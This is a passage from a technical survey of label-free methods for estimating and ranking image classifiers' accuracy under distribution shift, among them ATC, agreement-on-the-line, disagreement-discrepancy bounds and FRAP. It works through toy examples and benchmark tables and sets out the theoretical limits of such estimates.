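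ATC has no such systematic drop, because it estimates accuracy as the share of inputs that score above a threshold, but its estimate becomes noisier with fewer inputs. If 70% of inputs score above the threshold, the standard error of that share is 0.5 points with 10,000 inputs and 4.6 points with 100. Most of the differences between methods in these tables were measured on test sets of 10,000 images or more, and many would be too small to notice on a few hundred. If a method needs a fitted line, fitting it on random samples of the same size as the target data removes the systematic part of the error, though not the noise.

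## Ranking several models on the same unlabelled data

A hospital choosing among six trained classifiers needs to rank them correctly, or at least identify the best one, but it doesn't need to know the accuracy of each. An error that shifts every model's estimate by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. However, the scores must be comparable between models, which is difficult when the networks differ in their training and in the dimension and length of their features.

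### Scores that change while predictions do not

Three toy networks given the same thirty inputs show what can go wrong. Network A is the toy classifier with its points in their original positions. Network B doubles every feature vector of A and halves every class weight, which leaves all logits and predictions unchanged. Network C places every point 6 lower than A does, then doubles the features and halves the weights as B does. The lower positions make it misclassify the ten points of class 1, so it is less accurate than A and B.

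| Network | Accuracy | Dispersion Score | Dispersion Score with features scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 5.48 | 2.71 |
| B | 100% | 6.87 | 2.71 |
| C | 67% | 5.77 | 0.05 |

The raw Dispersion Score of Xie and colleagues ranks C above A. Scaling the features to length one corrects the order here but does not make scores comparable in general. Suppose A had a third feature coordinate that always equals 4 and has weight zero for every class. The logits would not change, but the normalised score would fall from 2.71 to 2.01 because the constant coordinate would take up part of the fixed length.

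Measures based on logits or softmax outputs avoid this problem, since A and B have identical logits. But training also affects how large the logits are, and average confidence ranks overconfident networks too high. ATC and DoC correct each network's estimate using its own source accuracy, which can change the ranking.

### The ranking half of the 2025 benchmark

Deng, Tu and colleagues tested the same twelve output-based measures on this task. Their ImageNet pool had 180 classifiers and 90 vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. They also ranked 65 CIFAR-10 networks, 45 tumour classifiers on Camelyon17, 66 classifiers of animals in camera-trap pictures (iWildCam), and a set of public DomainNet models. They call the last three collections WILDS, although DomainNet is a separate benchmark.

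The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and true performance, with signs reversed for distances so that higher is always better. The last column averages the three groups.

| Measure | ImageNet, 6 test sets | CIFAR-10, 4 test sets | WILDS group, 3 test sets | Mean of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| ATC | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 | 0.760 |
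| Class transport distance | 0.647 | 0.907 | 0.761 | 0.772 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.949 | 0.886 | 0.701 | 0.845 |
| COT | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.814 | 0.848 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.883 |

Correcting for each network's source accuracy clearly helps on ImageNet, where DoC reaches 0.935, compared with 0.809 for average confidence. ATC is almost perfect on the rebuilt test sets, with 0.994 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.992 on CIFAR-10.1. But Recht and colleagues had found that the order of models hardly changes on such sets, so source accuracy alone, which the benchmark does not include as a baseline, would probably have ranked them nearly as well.

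On Camelyon17, ATC's correlation is 0.111 and DoC's is 0.046, while the nuclear norm's is 0.772. Deng, Tu and colleagues attribute these low correlations to thresholds that do not carry over to the new domain. Class entropy, which measures only the spread of predictions, has a correlation of 0.581. This suggests that the weaker models put too many slides into one of the two classes, often with high confidence. Heavy noise on CIFAR-10 gives the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.220 for ATC and 0.959 for the class transport distance.

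The result is reversed on iWildCam, where the correlation is 0.912 for average confidence and −0.415 for class entropy, so class entropy tends to rank worse models higher. The dataset's 182 classes are very unequal in size, so a good model should not spread its predictions evenly across them.

The nuclear norm ranks first on only two of the thirteen test sets, but it never fails badly. Its lowest correlation is 0.727, compared with 0.682 for COT and 0.619 for SoftmaxCorr. SoftmaxCorr also uses more than the candidates' outputs to rank them, since it takes its expected class frequencies from a large vision-language model's predictions on the same images.

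The quality of the ranking also depends on the amount of target data. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, repeated the SoftmaxCorr ranking on random subsets of six test sets. Its correlation with accuracy dropped when they used 1% of the data, but was high and stable when they used 10% or more.

A score can have a high Spearman correlation with accuracy and still fail to pick the best model. If it puts the best of 20 models in fifth place and orders the other 19 correctly, the correlation is still 0.985. Deng, Tu and colleagues therefore also report a weighted form of Kendall's rank correlation, which gives more weight to mistakes near the top. On this measure, ATC is slightly ahead of the nuclear norm on ImageNet, at 0.916 against 0.901, and far behind on the WILDS group, at 0.391 against 0.747.

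### Does the ranking beat source accuracy?

The obvious alternative to these scores is to pick the model that does best on labelled source data. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) compares both approaches on six pretrained models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The target was PadChest, a collection that none of the six had been trained on. Three other collections served in turn as source data.

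They score each model with SUDO, an existing method for checking clinical systems without labels:

1. Sort the target images by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia and divide them into equal bins.
2. Label every image in a bin as healthy, add as many real pneumonia cases from the source data, and train a small classifier on the model's features to tell the two groups apart. Measure its AUROC on held-out source data.
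3. Repeat this with the bin labelled as pneumonia and real healthy cases added.
4. Take the difference between the two AUROC values. It is large if the bin contains mostly one class, and near zero if the bin is mixed.
5. Average the absolute differences, starting with the most extreme bins and working inwards, and use the area under the resulting curve as the model's score.

When each model had a small classification head trained on source labels, the score's rank correlation with true AUROC was 0.943 for all three sources, so each ranking of the six models had one pair of neighbours swapped. Ranking by source AUROC gave correlations of 1.000, 0.829 and 0.943. Without trained heads, source AUROC ranked the models better than the score did for two of the three sources.

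The label-free score, SUDO, did better than source AUROC when held-out source data were scarce. With 100 held-out images from the NIH collection, its average correlation was 0.911, against 0.749 for source AUROC. With 50 images from MIMIC-CXR, the largest source, the figures were 0.683 and 0.605. This comparison somewhat favours SUDO, because Larrea and colleagues reduced only the held-out data. SUDO could still use all the labelled training data, which for MIMIC-CXR is about 30,000 images.

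They also subsampled the target images so that pneumonia was as common as in the source data. They consider this a control rather than a requirement, but it needs target labels and removes one kind of shift from the test. Because the score uses absolute differences, a model with reversed probabilities would receive the same score as the original.

### Scores from source features alone

Some methods rank models before any target data exist. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compare checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save at intervals during training. For each class, they build a graph from the features of labelled source images. Two images are connected if each is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, and closer pairs get a larger weight w_ij. With W for the matrix of weights and D for the diagonal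 matrix of each point's total weight, the normalised Laplacian of the graph is

L = I − D^(−½) W D^(−½).

Their "torsion" is the sum of log λ over all positive eigenvalues λ of L. It tends to be higher when a graph has many alternative routes between its points. For three points in a row, with connections of weight 1, L has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, so the torsion is log 2 = 0.69. Connecting the two ends to form a triangle changes the eigenvalues to 0, 1.5 and 1.5 and raises the torsion to 0.81.

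Their other measure, Ollivier–Ricci curvature, compares the neighbourhoods of two connected points u and v:

κ(u, v) = 1 − W₁(μ_u, μ_v) / d(u, v).

Here μ_u spreads a total weight of one over the neighbours of u, W₁ is the smallest average distance the weight must move to turn μ_u into μ_v, and d is the distance between u and v along the graph. Curvature is high when neighbourhoods overlap. It is 0 for each connection in the row of three points and 0.5 for each connection in the triangle.

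Hazratian and Zia expect robust checkpoints to have low torsion and high curvature. The triangle has more of both than the row, so the two measures can rank even tiny graphs differently. Their combined score, GeoScore, is standardised torsion minus standardised curvature. They intend it for comparing checkpoints within one training run, not unrelated models.

#### What the checkpoints showed

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with accuracy on shifted data was −0.88 for torsion and +0.68 for curvature. Two much simpler measures correlated more strongly with accuracy. These were the average length of the feature vectors (−0.91) and anisotropy, the degree to which features concentrate in a few directions (+0.93).

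The checkpoint with the lowest torsion had the highest accuracy of any checkpoint on CIFAR-10.1, 89.75%. It was also the last checkpoint, so always choosing the last one would have done as well. Selecting by GeoScore gave an earlier checkpoint with 86.25% accuracy, and selecting by curvature alone gave one with 71.25%.

A second test, on Tiny-ImageNet-C, is hard to interpret. Torsion does not use the target data, so with the same checkpoints and source features it must select the same checkpoint for every target. Hazratian and Zia describe both as the same in the two tests, but torsion selected epoch 199 in the first and epoch 20 in the second, so something in the set-up must have differed.

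*TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) adds a third measure, which reflects loops and disconnected pieces in the class graphs. The score is a sum of five terms with non-negative weights: torsion, negative curvature, the new measure, the disagreement between torsion and curvature, and the product of the last two. A lower score should mean a more robust checkpoint. The weights are trained on source data alone, to keep the score the same when the features are rotated or given slight noise and to raise it when labels or features are shuffled.

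On 21 checkpoints of a ResNet-18, TopoGeoScore had a rank correlation of −0.945 with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, compared with −0.913 for torsion alone. The full score ordered the checkpoints more accurately, but both scores selected the same one.

Much of such a correlation can come from training time, because accuracy and geometry both change steadily during training. Hazratian and colleagues checked this on a network that classifies scientific papers, with papers from later years as the target data. One measure of how the features cluster had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but this fell to −0.29 after they controlled for epoch and validation accuracy. The main CIFAR-10 correlations have no such correction.

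#### The control experiments

Both papers test whether the correlation disappears when they assign class labels at random, shuffle the features, or reconnect the graph while keeping each point's number of connections. In the earlier paper, the correlations of torsion and curvature collapsed or changed sign in all three tests. In *TopoGeoScore*, the correlations of the leading measures collapsed when the features were shuffled or the graph was reconnected, but largely remained when the labels were random. If the later result is right, most of the signal comes from the general arrangement of the features rather than the shape of each class.

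The TopoGeoScore rose by 2.03 on average when the features were shuffled, by 0.63 with random labels, and hardly at all after a rotation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score's weights were trained to produce that behaviour.

#### One score for every target

A source-only score gives a model one number regardless of the target dataset, so it cannot predict which datasets the model will do badly on. On CIFAR-10-C, TopoGeoScore's correlation with accuracy over the 21 checkpoints was between −0.86 and −0.96 within a single severity of corruption. When Hazratian and colleagues pooled all five severities, the correlation weakened to −0.641, because a checkpoint's score stays the same while its accuracy falls, for example from 92.5% to 70.5%.

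Pooling also casts doubt on one of their conclusions. When they removed the training term that keeps the score stable under harmless changes, the accuracy of the selected checkpoint fell from 92.536% to 70.546%, and they call the term critical. But the checkpoint selected by the full score has exactly these accuracies at the mildest and heaviest severities, respectively. The score without the term therefore probably selected the same checkpoint, which was then evaluated on more heavily corrupted images.

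Feature geometry may be a better guide to how well a model transfers to new classes than to its accuracy on shifted images of the old ones. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 ImageNet architectures. They predicted that the set whose classes occupy more dimensions and are less compressed towards single points would transfer better to nine other image collections. They tested this by training a new linear head on labels from each collection.

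The measures gave a clear prediction for 14 architectures, and it was correct in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was correct in only about a third of the same comparisons. For the largest vision transformer, the geometric rule was correct in only one of nine comparisons. Chou and colleagues found that, on corrupted images with unchanged classes, source accuracy was the best predictor and the geometric relation did not hold.

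### Choosing a starting point for domain adaptation

Before adapting a network to unlabelled target data, a practitioner must choose a pretrained feature extractor and a labelled source dataset. *PAS* (Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester, 2026) proposes the Potential Adaptability Score to guide that choice. The score predicts, before adaptation, how accurate the adapted model will be. An earlier measure, the Transfer Score from *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?* (2023), evaluates models after adaptation.

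PAS scales all features to length one and computes the centroid of each source class. For target input i, let d_1i be the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) to the nearest centroid and d_2i the distance to the second nearest. Over M target inputs,

PAS = average of (d_2i − d_1i) / d_2i.

A point in the direction of a centroid scores 1, and a point halfway between two centroids scores 0. In the toy example, a point turned by 40 degrees is at distances of 0.234 and 0.826 from its two nearest centroids, which gives a score of 0.72. After the 120-degree turn, PAS is 1 even though every point lies on a wrong centroid, so like the other label-free scores, it doesn't detect these errors.

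Diniz and colleagues compared PAS with the published accuracies of many adaptation methods on four benchmarks. Over all combinations of source, target and feature extractor, the rank correlation was 0.88 for PAS and 0.37 for MMD. The PAS correlation was lower within each benchmark (0.81 on Office-Home, 0.78 on Office-31, 0.60 on ImageCLEF and 0.56 on DomainNet), so part of the overall correlation comes from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones. A user normally has one fixed target, and for single targets the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.83.

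With a ResNet-50 on Office-Home, PAS identified the best source for all four targets. With a ResNet-101 on DomainNet, it did so for two of four targets, and its choices for the other two gave accuracies 3.0 and 3.8 points below those of the best source.

Unlike MMD, PAS can give different values for the two directions between a pair of domains. This is useful because adapting from drawings to photographs may be easier than the reverse. But PAS can rank the two directions wrongly. With the ResNet-50, adapting from clip art to artistic images reached 62.0% accuracy with a PAS of 0.107, while the reverse reached 53.5% with a higher PAS of 0.128.

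PAS worked less well on ImageCLEF, where many pictures contain several objects. A photograph labelled "person" may also show a car, and its features may lie very close to the centroid for cars. PAS then counts the photograph as easy, although the adapted classifier is likely to get it wrong.

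## What unlabelled data cannot reveal, and what outside information adds

Turning every feature of the toy classifier by 120 degrees reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% but changed none of the label-free scores. Before the turn, ten points lie at each of three positions, and each group belongs to the class whose weight points towards it. The turn moves each group to a position that another group occupied, so the points at each position now belong to a different class. No other label-free score could have detected the change, because without labels the two datasets are the same thirty vectors.

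The model and the source data are also the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these and the unlabelled target data must return the same estimate for both. If that estimate is â per cent, it is wrong by 100 − â points in one case and by â points in the other. The two errors add up to 100, so at least one is 50 points or more.

Accuracies in between are equally hard to tell apart. If only three of the ten points in each class turn by 120 degrees, accuracy is 70% and the thirty vectors are still the same.

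### The formal limit

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They assume that a method knows the exact distributions of labelled source data, P_S(x, y), and target inputs, P_T(x), so there is no sampling error. The method can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target data if and only if these distributions, together with the assumptions about the shift, allow only one possible P_T(y | x).

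One direction of the proof is immediate because P_T(x) and P_T(y | x) together determine every classifier's accuracy. For the other direction, suppose two candidates for P_T(y | x), P and P′, both fit everything known but differ on some inputs. With two classes, a classifier can output, on each of those inputs, the class that is less likely under P than under P′. Its error is then higher under P than under P′, and nothing in the available data shows which is true.

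The result covers arbitrary classifiers. For one fixed classifier, two candidates can give the same accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the average probability that the predicted class is correct. However, the toy example shows that the problem can still arise for a fixed classifier.

The same obstacle affects methods that predict a set of possible classes for each input instead of estimating accuracy. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that no method can guarantee useful sets for every class without target labels when the shift is unrestricted, because source labels and target inputs do not constrain P_T(y | x).

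### Assumptions that give an answer

Assuming either covariate shift or label shift gives a unique answer for the target accuracy, but the two answers differ. Suppose a classifier calls a patient sick whenever a certain finding is present. In the source data, 90 of 100 sick patients and 30 of 100 healthy patients have the finding, so the classifier is right on 90 + 70 = 160 of the 200, or 80%. In the unlabelled target data, 36% of patients have the finding, down from 60%.

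Under covariate shift, P(y | x) stays the same, so the source rates also apply to the target. In the source data, 90 of the 120 patients with the finding (75%) were sick, and 70 of the 80 without it (87.5%) were healthy. Since 36% of target patients have the finding, target accuracy is 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%. The general method weights each labelled source example by P_T(x) / P_S(x) and computes the weighted share of correct predictions.

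Under label shift, the finding is still present in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. If a share s of target patients is sick and 36% of target patients have the finding, then 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.36, so s is 0.1. The classifier is right on 90% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones, so its target accuracy is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 70 = 72%. The importance weights are P_T(y) / P_S(y).

The same unlabelled data thus imply that accuracy rose by 3 points or fell by 8, depending on the assumption. Garg and colleagues show this with two overlapping bell curves. They state that the two answers differ for every classifier, but their derivation contains a sign error. The answers are the same if the source classes are equally common and the classifier's cut-off lies halfway between the curves. Their conclusion still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the answers differ.

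Covariate shift assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same. It also requires every kind of target input to occur in the source data (overlap). Photographs hardly ever repeat pixel for pixel, so in practice the assumption has to apply to a summary of the input, such as its features. The 120-degree turn violates the assumption for features, because the feature vector (0, 4) belongs to class 1 in the source data and class 3 in the target data, even if people would label the original images as before.

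Label shift assumes that the appearance of each class doesn't change, so it excludes blur, a new scanner or a new camera. The classes must also differ enough for us to recover their proportions. If the finding were equally common among sick and healthy patients, its frequency would contain no information about s.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a family of shifts that includes both covariate shift and label shift. This broader assumption is easier to satisfy, but both 83% and 72% remain possible in the example, so choosing between them requires something beyond the assumption.

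### A changed population or faulty data

In deployed systems, the inputs can also change because the software that records them has broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026) illustrates this with a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will not renew their subscriptions. Recorded listening may fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a failed database join replaces some customers' activity with zeros, which has no effect on whether they leave. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases.

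In the paper, Joran Leest and colleagues simulated each cause separately and both together, and compared two standard methods of estimating the model's F1 score. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. Optimal transport, as used here, matches target inputs to labelled reference inputs and assumes that only the recorded values changed, not the outcomes. The table gives the mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1.

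| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds. When it doesn't, the estimate is worse than simply reporting the old score.

The proposed remedy uses information from outside the input data, namely the pipeline's own records of what went wrong:

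1. Read from the pipeline's logs which operations changed, for example the share of failed joins.
2. Reproduce the same faults on labelled reference data.
3. Weight the reference examples to match the current population, using only variables that the faults did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered reference data and score it against the known labels.

Over twelve public tabular datasets with simulated missing values, this reduced the average error in estimated F1 from 4.0 points with importance weighting to 2.6. On the subscription data it reduced the error from 9.9 to 6.8 points. On loan-default data with missing values, however, the combined method did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 3.4 points against 2.9.

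The method also depends on knowing about every relevant change. In a twelve-week simulation, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of departing customers nearly doubled. None of the simulated faults caused this fall, which was already present in the original data. Real outcomes became available after 37 days, so an operator would have learned of the fall more than a month late.

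### Confident errors caused by shortcuts

The 120-degree turn is artificial, but networks that rely on spurious features can fail in much the same way. These features correlate with the label in the training data but don't determine it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) includes experiments on coloured handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label reverses at test time. Standard methods kept high accuracy where the relation held and did poorly where it reversed.

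In an extreme case, unlabelled data may give no sign that accuracy has fallen. Suppose there are two equally common classes of digit and two colours, and the colour matches the class in 90% of source images but only 10% of target images. A classifier that uses colour alone falls from 90% to 10% accuracy. Both colours are still equally common, so the distributions of its features, confidences and predicted classes do not change. A classifier that also uses the digit's shape would show some change, because the target images often combine shapes and colours in ways that were rare in the source images.

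The well-documented Waterbirds task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most training photographs show waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that a network with standard training was only 57.3% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. Rebalancing the training data using known group labels raised this to 85.8%.

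Tests of label-free methods have rarely included such data. *ODP-Bench*, by Yu and colleagues, is an exception. It used the worst subgroups of Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert as target data. CelebA contains portraits, and most blond people in its training data are women, while the target set consists mostly of blond men. CheXpert contains chest X-rays. Across the benchmark's 29 datasets, the ten label-free methods mostly did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

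A network that relies on a shortcut can be confident when it is wrong, because its confidence depends on the same shortcut as its prediction. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. A spurious correlation tilts the boundary, and the classifier is highly confident about some points it misclassifies because they lie far from the boundary on the wrong side. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes a similar failure in image segmentation, where a model outlines an object cleanly but assigns it the wrong class. Checking the quality of the outline would not detect the error.

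Kumar found that slightly disturbing the inputs of a fully trained network flipped its predictions far more often for training images that contradict the shortcut than for those that fit it, because the network had memorised the contradicting images individually. Using this signal to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8%. The signal may not carry over to target data. The network has not memorised the target images, so it would probably apply the shortcut even to those that contradict it, and its wrong predictions would be stable.

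A change in a feature can lower accuracy even when the feature has no visible relation to the label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images that all had a line added to one colour channel, regardless of class. Making the line brighter at test time, as a camera fault might, lowered accuracy by at least 27 points.

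### Agreement between independently trained models

Comparing the classifier with a second model gives a lower limit on their combined error rate, without any assumption about the shift. If two models predict different classes for an input with one correct label, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of the target data, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so at least one model has an error rate of 10% or more. The comparison gives no upper limit, because the models can agree and both be wrong.

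On ordinary test data, agreement between two networks can be a good estimate of accuracy. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes the finding that two networks with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights or data order, agree about as often as each is right. This does not hold reliably on shifted data. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, using agreement directly as the estimate gave an error of 17.9 points on Amazon reviews, compared with 1.6 for ATC.

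Miller and colleagues showed that, on many benchmarks, a straight line relates different models' source accuracies to their target accuracies. Fitting that line requires target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) later showed that the agreement between pairs of neural networks, which can be measured without labels, usually follows almost the same line.

Their simpler method, ALine-S, has four steps, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

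1. Collect several networks. Measure each network's accuracy on source data, and each pair's agreement on source and on target data.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to all these shares, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1 and makes the relation straighter.
3. Fit a line to the pairs: Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
4. Estimate each network's target accuracy as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b).

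For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network with 95% source accuracy has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, and the estimated accuracy is Φ(1.192) = 88.3%. The true accuracy line had a = 0.834 and b = −0.228, which gives 87.4%, about one point lower.

A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the target data. For every pair, the fitted line implies that

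average of Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × [average of Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)],

where the averages are over the two networks. With at least three networks, least squares can solve these equations for all the target accuracies at once. The table shows how well the lines fit and the mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Target data | R² of accuracy line | R² of agreement line | Error of ALine-D | Error of ATC |
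|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Where the lines fit well, ALine-D is about as accurate as ATC. Its main advantage is that a user can see without labels when the agreement line fits poorly, as it does on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, and distrust the estimate. ALine-D still had less than half of ATC's error on both datasets, although average confidence did slightly better than ALine-D on iWildCam, with an error of 4.5 points.

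Baek and colleagues also applied the method to checkpoints saved during a single training run, which avoids training many networks from scratch. The errors were 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. However, the agreement line matched the accuracy line only for neural networks. Other classifiers, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour methods, could also have straight agreement lines, but with a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line.

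#### When the relation breaks

The agreement line can fit well without matching the accuracy line. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) analysed a simplified regression network with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. Whether disagreement followed a line depended on the number of parameters and on what the two models shared, such as training data or initial weights. When it did, the disagreement and error lines had the same slope but could have different intercepts. Unlabelled data reveal only the disagreement intercept, so accuracy estimates based on it can be consistently too high or too low.

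The relation between source and target accuracy does not always hold. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) lists SearchQA, a question-answering dataset, as an exception alongside Camelyon17. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can make the correlation negative, so that models with higher source accuracy tend to have lower target accuracy.

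Shared mistakes are the most serious case. If several networks had learned the toy arrangement and the target features rotated by 120 degrees in each of them, every pair would agree on every point before and after the rotation. An accuracy estimate based on agreement would then be 100%, while the true accuracy was 0%. Networks trained on the same data can easily learn the same shortcut, so training them separately does not make their errors independent.

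### A second head trained to disagree

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) keep the network's features and train a second linear head, the critic, to agree with the deployed classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data. This is a search for the most pessimistic alternative that still fits the source data, so it does not rely on two models happening to make different mistakes.

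Let D_S(h, h′) and D_T(h, h′) be the shares of source and target inputs on which classifiers h and h′ differ. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = D_T(h, h′) − D_S(h, h′).

If h′ were the true labelling y*, these shares would be the error rates of h, so

target error = source error + Δ(h, y*).

This equation holds by definition, but y* is unknown on the target data. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the critic and assume that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′), which means that the true labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic's labels. With n_S source and n_T target inputs, the following bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

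target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)],

where the first two terms on the right are measured on held-out samples. The last term allows for sampling error. For δ = 0.01 and 10,000 inputs of each kind, it is 3.4 points. With only 68 target inputs, the size of the smallest test sets in the experiments, it is almost 19 points.

Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic with cross-entropy loss on source inputs, using the classifier's predictions as labels. On target inputs, they use a loss that falls as the critic's logit for the classifier's predicted class drops below the average of the critic's other logits. They repeat the training with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

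The toy classifier shows how the bound behaves. The table leaves out the sampling term and assumes the best possible critic.

| Change to all thirty points | True accuracy | Largest Δ | Lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Move up by 3 | 100% | 0.67 | 33% |
| Move up by 6 | 33% | 1 | 0% |
| Turn by 120 degrees | 0% | 0 | 100% |

The bound is valid but conservative after the two upward moves. Moving up by 3 makes no prediction wrong, but a critic can label the source points correctly and still disagree with the classifier on twenty of the thirty target points. After the turn, the bound is completely wrong. The target features are the same set as the source features, so any critic that agrees with the classifier on the source also agrees with it on the target. The true labelling has a discrepancy of 1, which violates the assumption.

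Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. No one can verify the assumption for a new dataset without target labels. The argument for it is that simple labelling rules on good features are more plausible than complicated ones, and that nobody chose the true labels to make the classifier fail.

That argument held up well across 11 image benchmarks. The table covers networks without domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart. The last column gives the share of cases in which the method did not overestimate accuracy.

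| Method | MAE in points | Accuracy not overestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% |
| ATC with negative entropy | 6.7 | 30% |
| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Bound, critic on logits | 15.0 | 99% |
| Same, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

ATC and COT have smaller errors than the bound, but they overestimated accuracy in at least 70% of cases. The bound is therefore the better choice when overestimating accuracy is dangerous, but a poor one when someone needs a close estimate. Using logits instead of features gives the critic fewer ways to disagree with the classifier and so tightens the bound.

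Domain-adversarial training weakens the method because it removes the differences between source and target features that a critic uses. For networks trained this way, the bound on logits was valid in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from their assumption, which is an advantage over methods whose failures have no known cause.

### A foundation model as a reference

A critic still uses the deployed network's features, so it cannot detect an error that those features hide. A separate model with different training may. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) introduces FRAP (Fused Reference Alignment Prediction), which uses CLIP or SigLIP, two models trained on large collections of images and text. The method has four steps:

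1. Compute the reference model's similarity score for each target image and class, and turn the scores into probabilities with a temperature τ. Choose τ so that these probabilities are, on average, as close as possible to the classifier's, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence.
2. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, weighting each model by its confidence.
3. Score each image by the inner product of the classifier's probabilities and the fused ones.
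4. Turn the scores into an accuracy estimate with a threshold set on source data, as in ATC.

Suppose the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the reference model gives 0.7 and 0.3, the weights are 0.53 and 0.47, the fused probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 0.65. If the reference model instead gives 0.3 and 0.7, the fused probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43, and the score falls to 0.54.

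Over 18 groups of test sets, FRAP with CLIP had an average MAE of 6.53 points. The next best method, COTT (COT with a threshold), averaged 6.72. FRAP's lead comes entirely from the four CIFAR groups, where it averaged 5.2 points and COTT averaged 12.0. On the other 14 groups, COTT had the lower error, averaging 5.2 points to FRAP's 6.9.

FRAP's error also depends on the reference model and temperature. With SigLIP, FRAP's average error was 7.32 points, but a fixed temperature reduced it to 5.65, lower than any other result in the comparison. Choosing between these versions for a new dataset would require labels.

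When Li and colleagues replaced the reference model in their method, FRAP, with random probabilities, the average error was 8.10 points, still lower than ATC's 8.45. Most of the estimate's accuracy therefore seems to come from the classifier's own outputs and the source threshold, not the reference model. Treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave a larger error of 10.32 points.

FRAP can in principle detect a failure like the 120-degree turn, because CLIP's features do not turn with the classifier's. But its first step chooses the temperature that brings the reference model's probabilities closest to the classifier's. If both models are confident but disagree on every image, this temperature flattens the reference probabilities towards an even split, which weakens the disagreement that would reveal the error. A fixed temperature avoids this problem, but detection also requires the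 reference model to be right on the images that the classifier gets wrong.

### What a few labels add

A small random sample of labelled target data gives similar average accuracy to FRAP. If someone labels n target inputs and the classifier's true accuracy is p, the share of correct predictions in the sample has a standard deviation of

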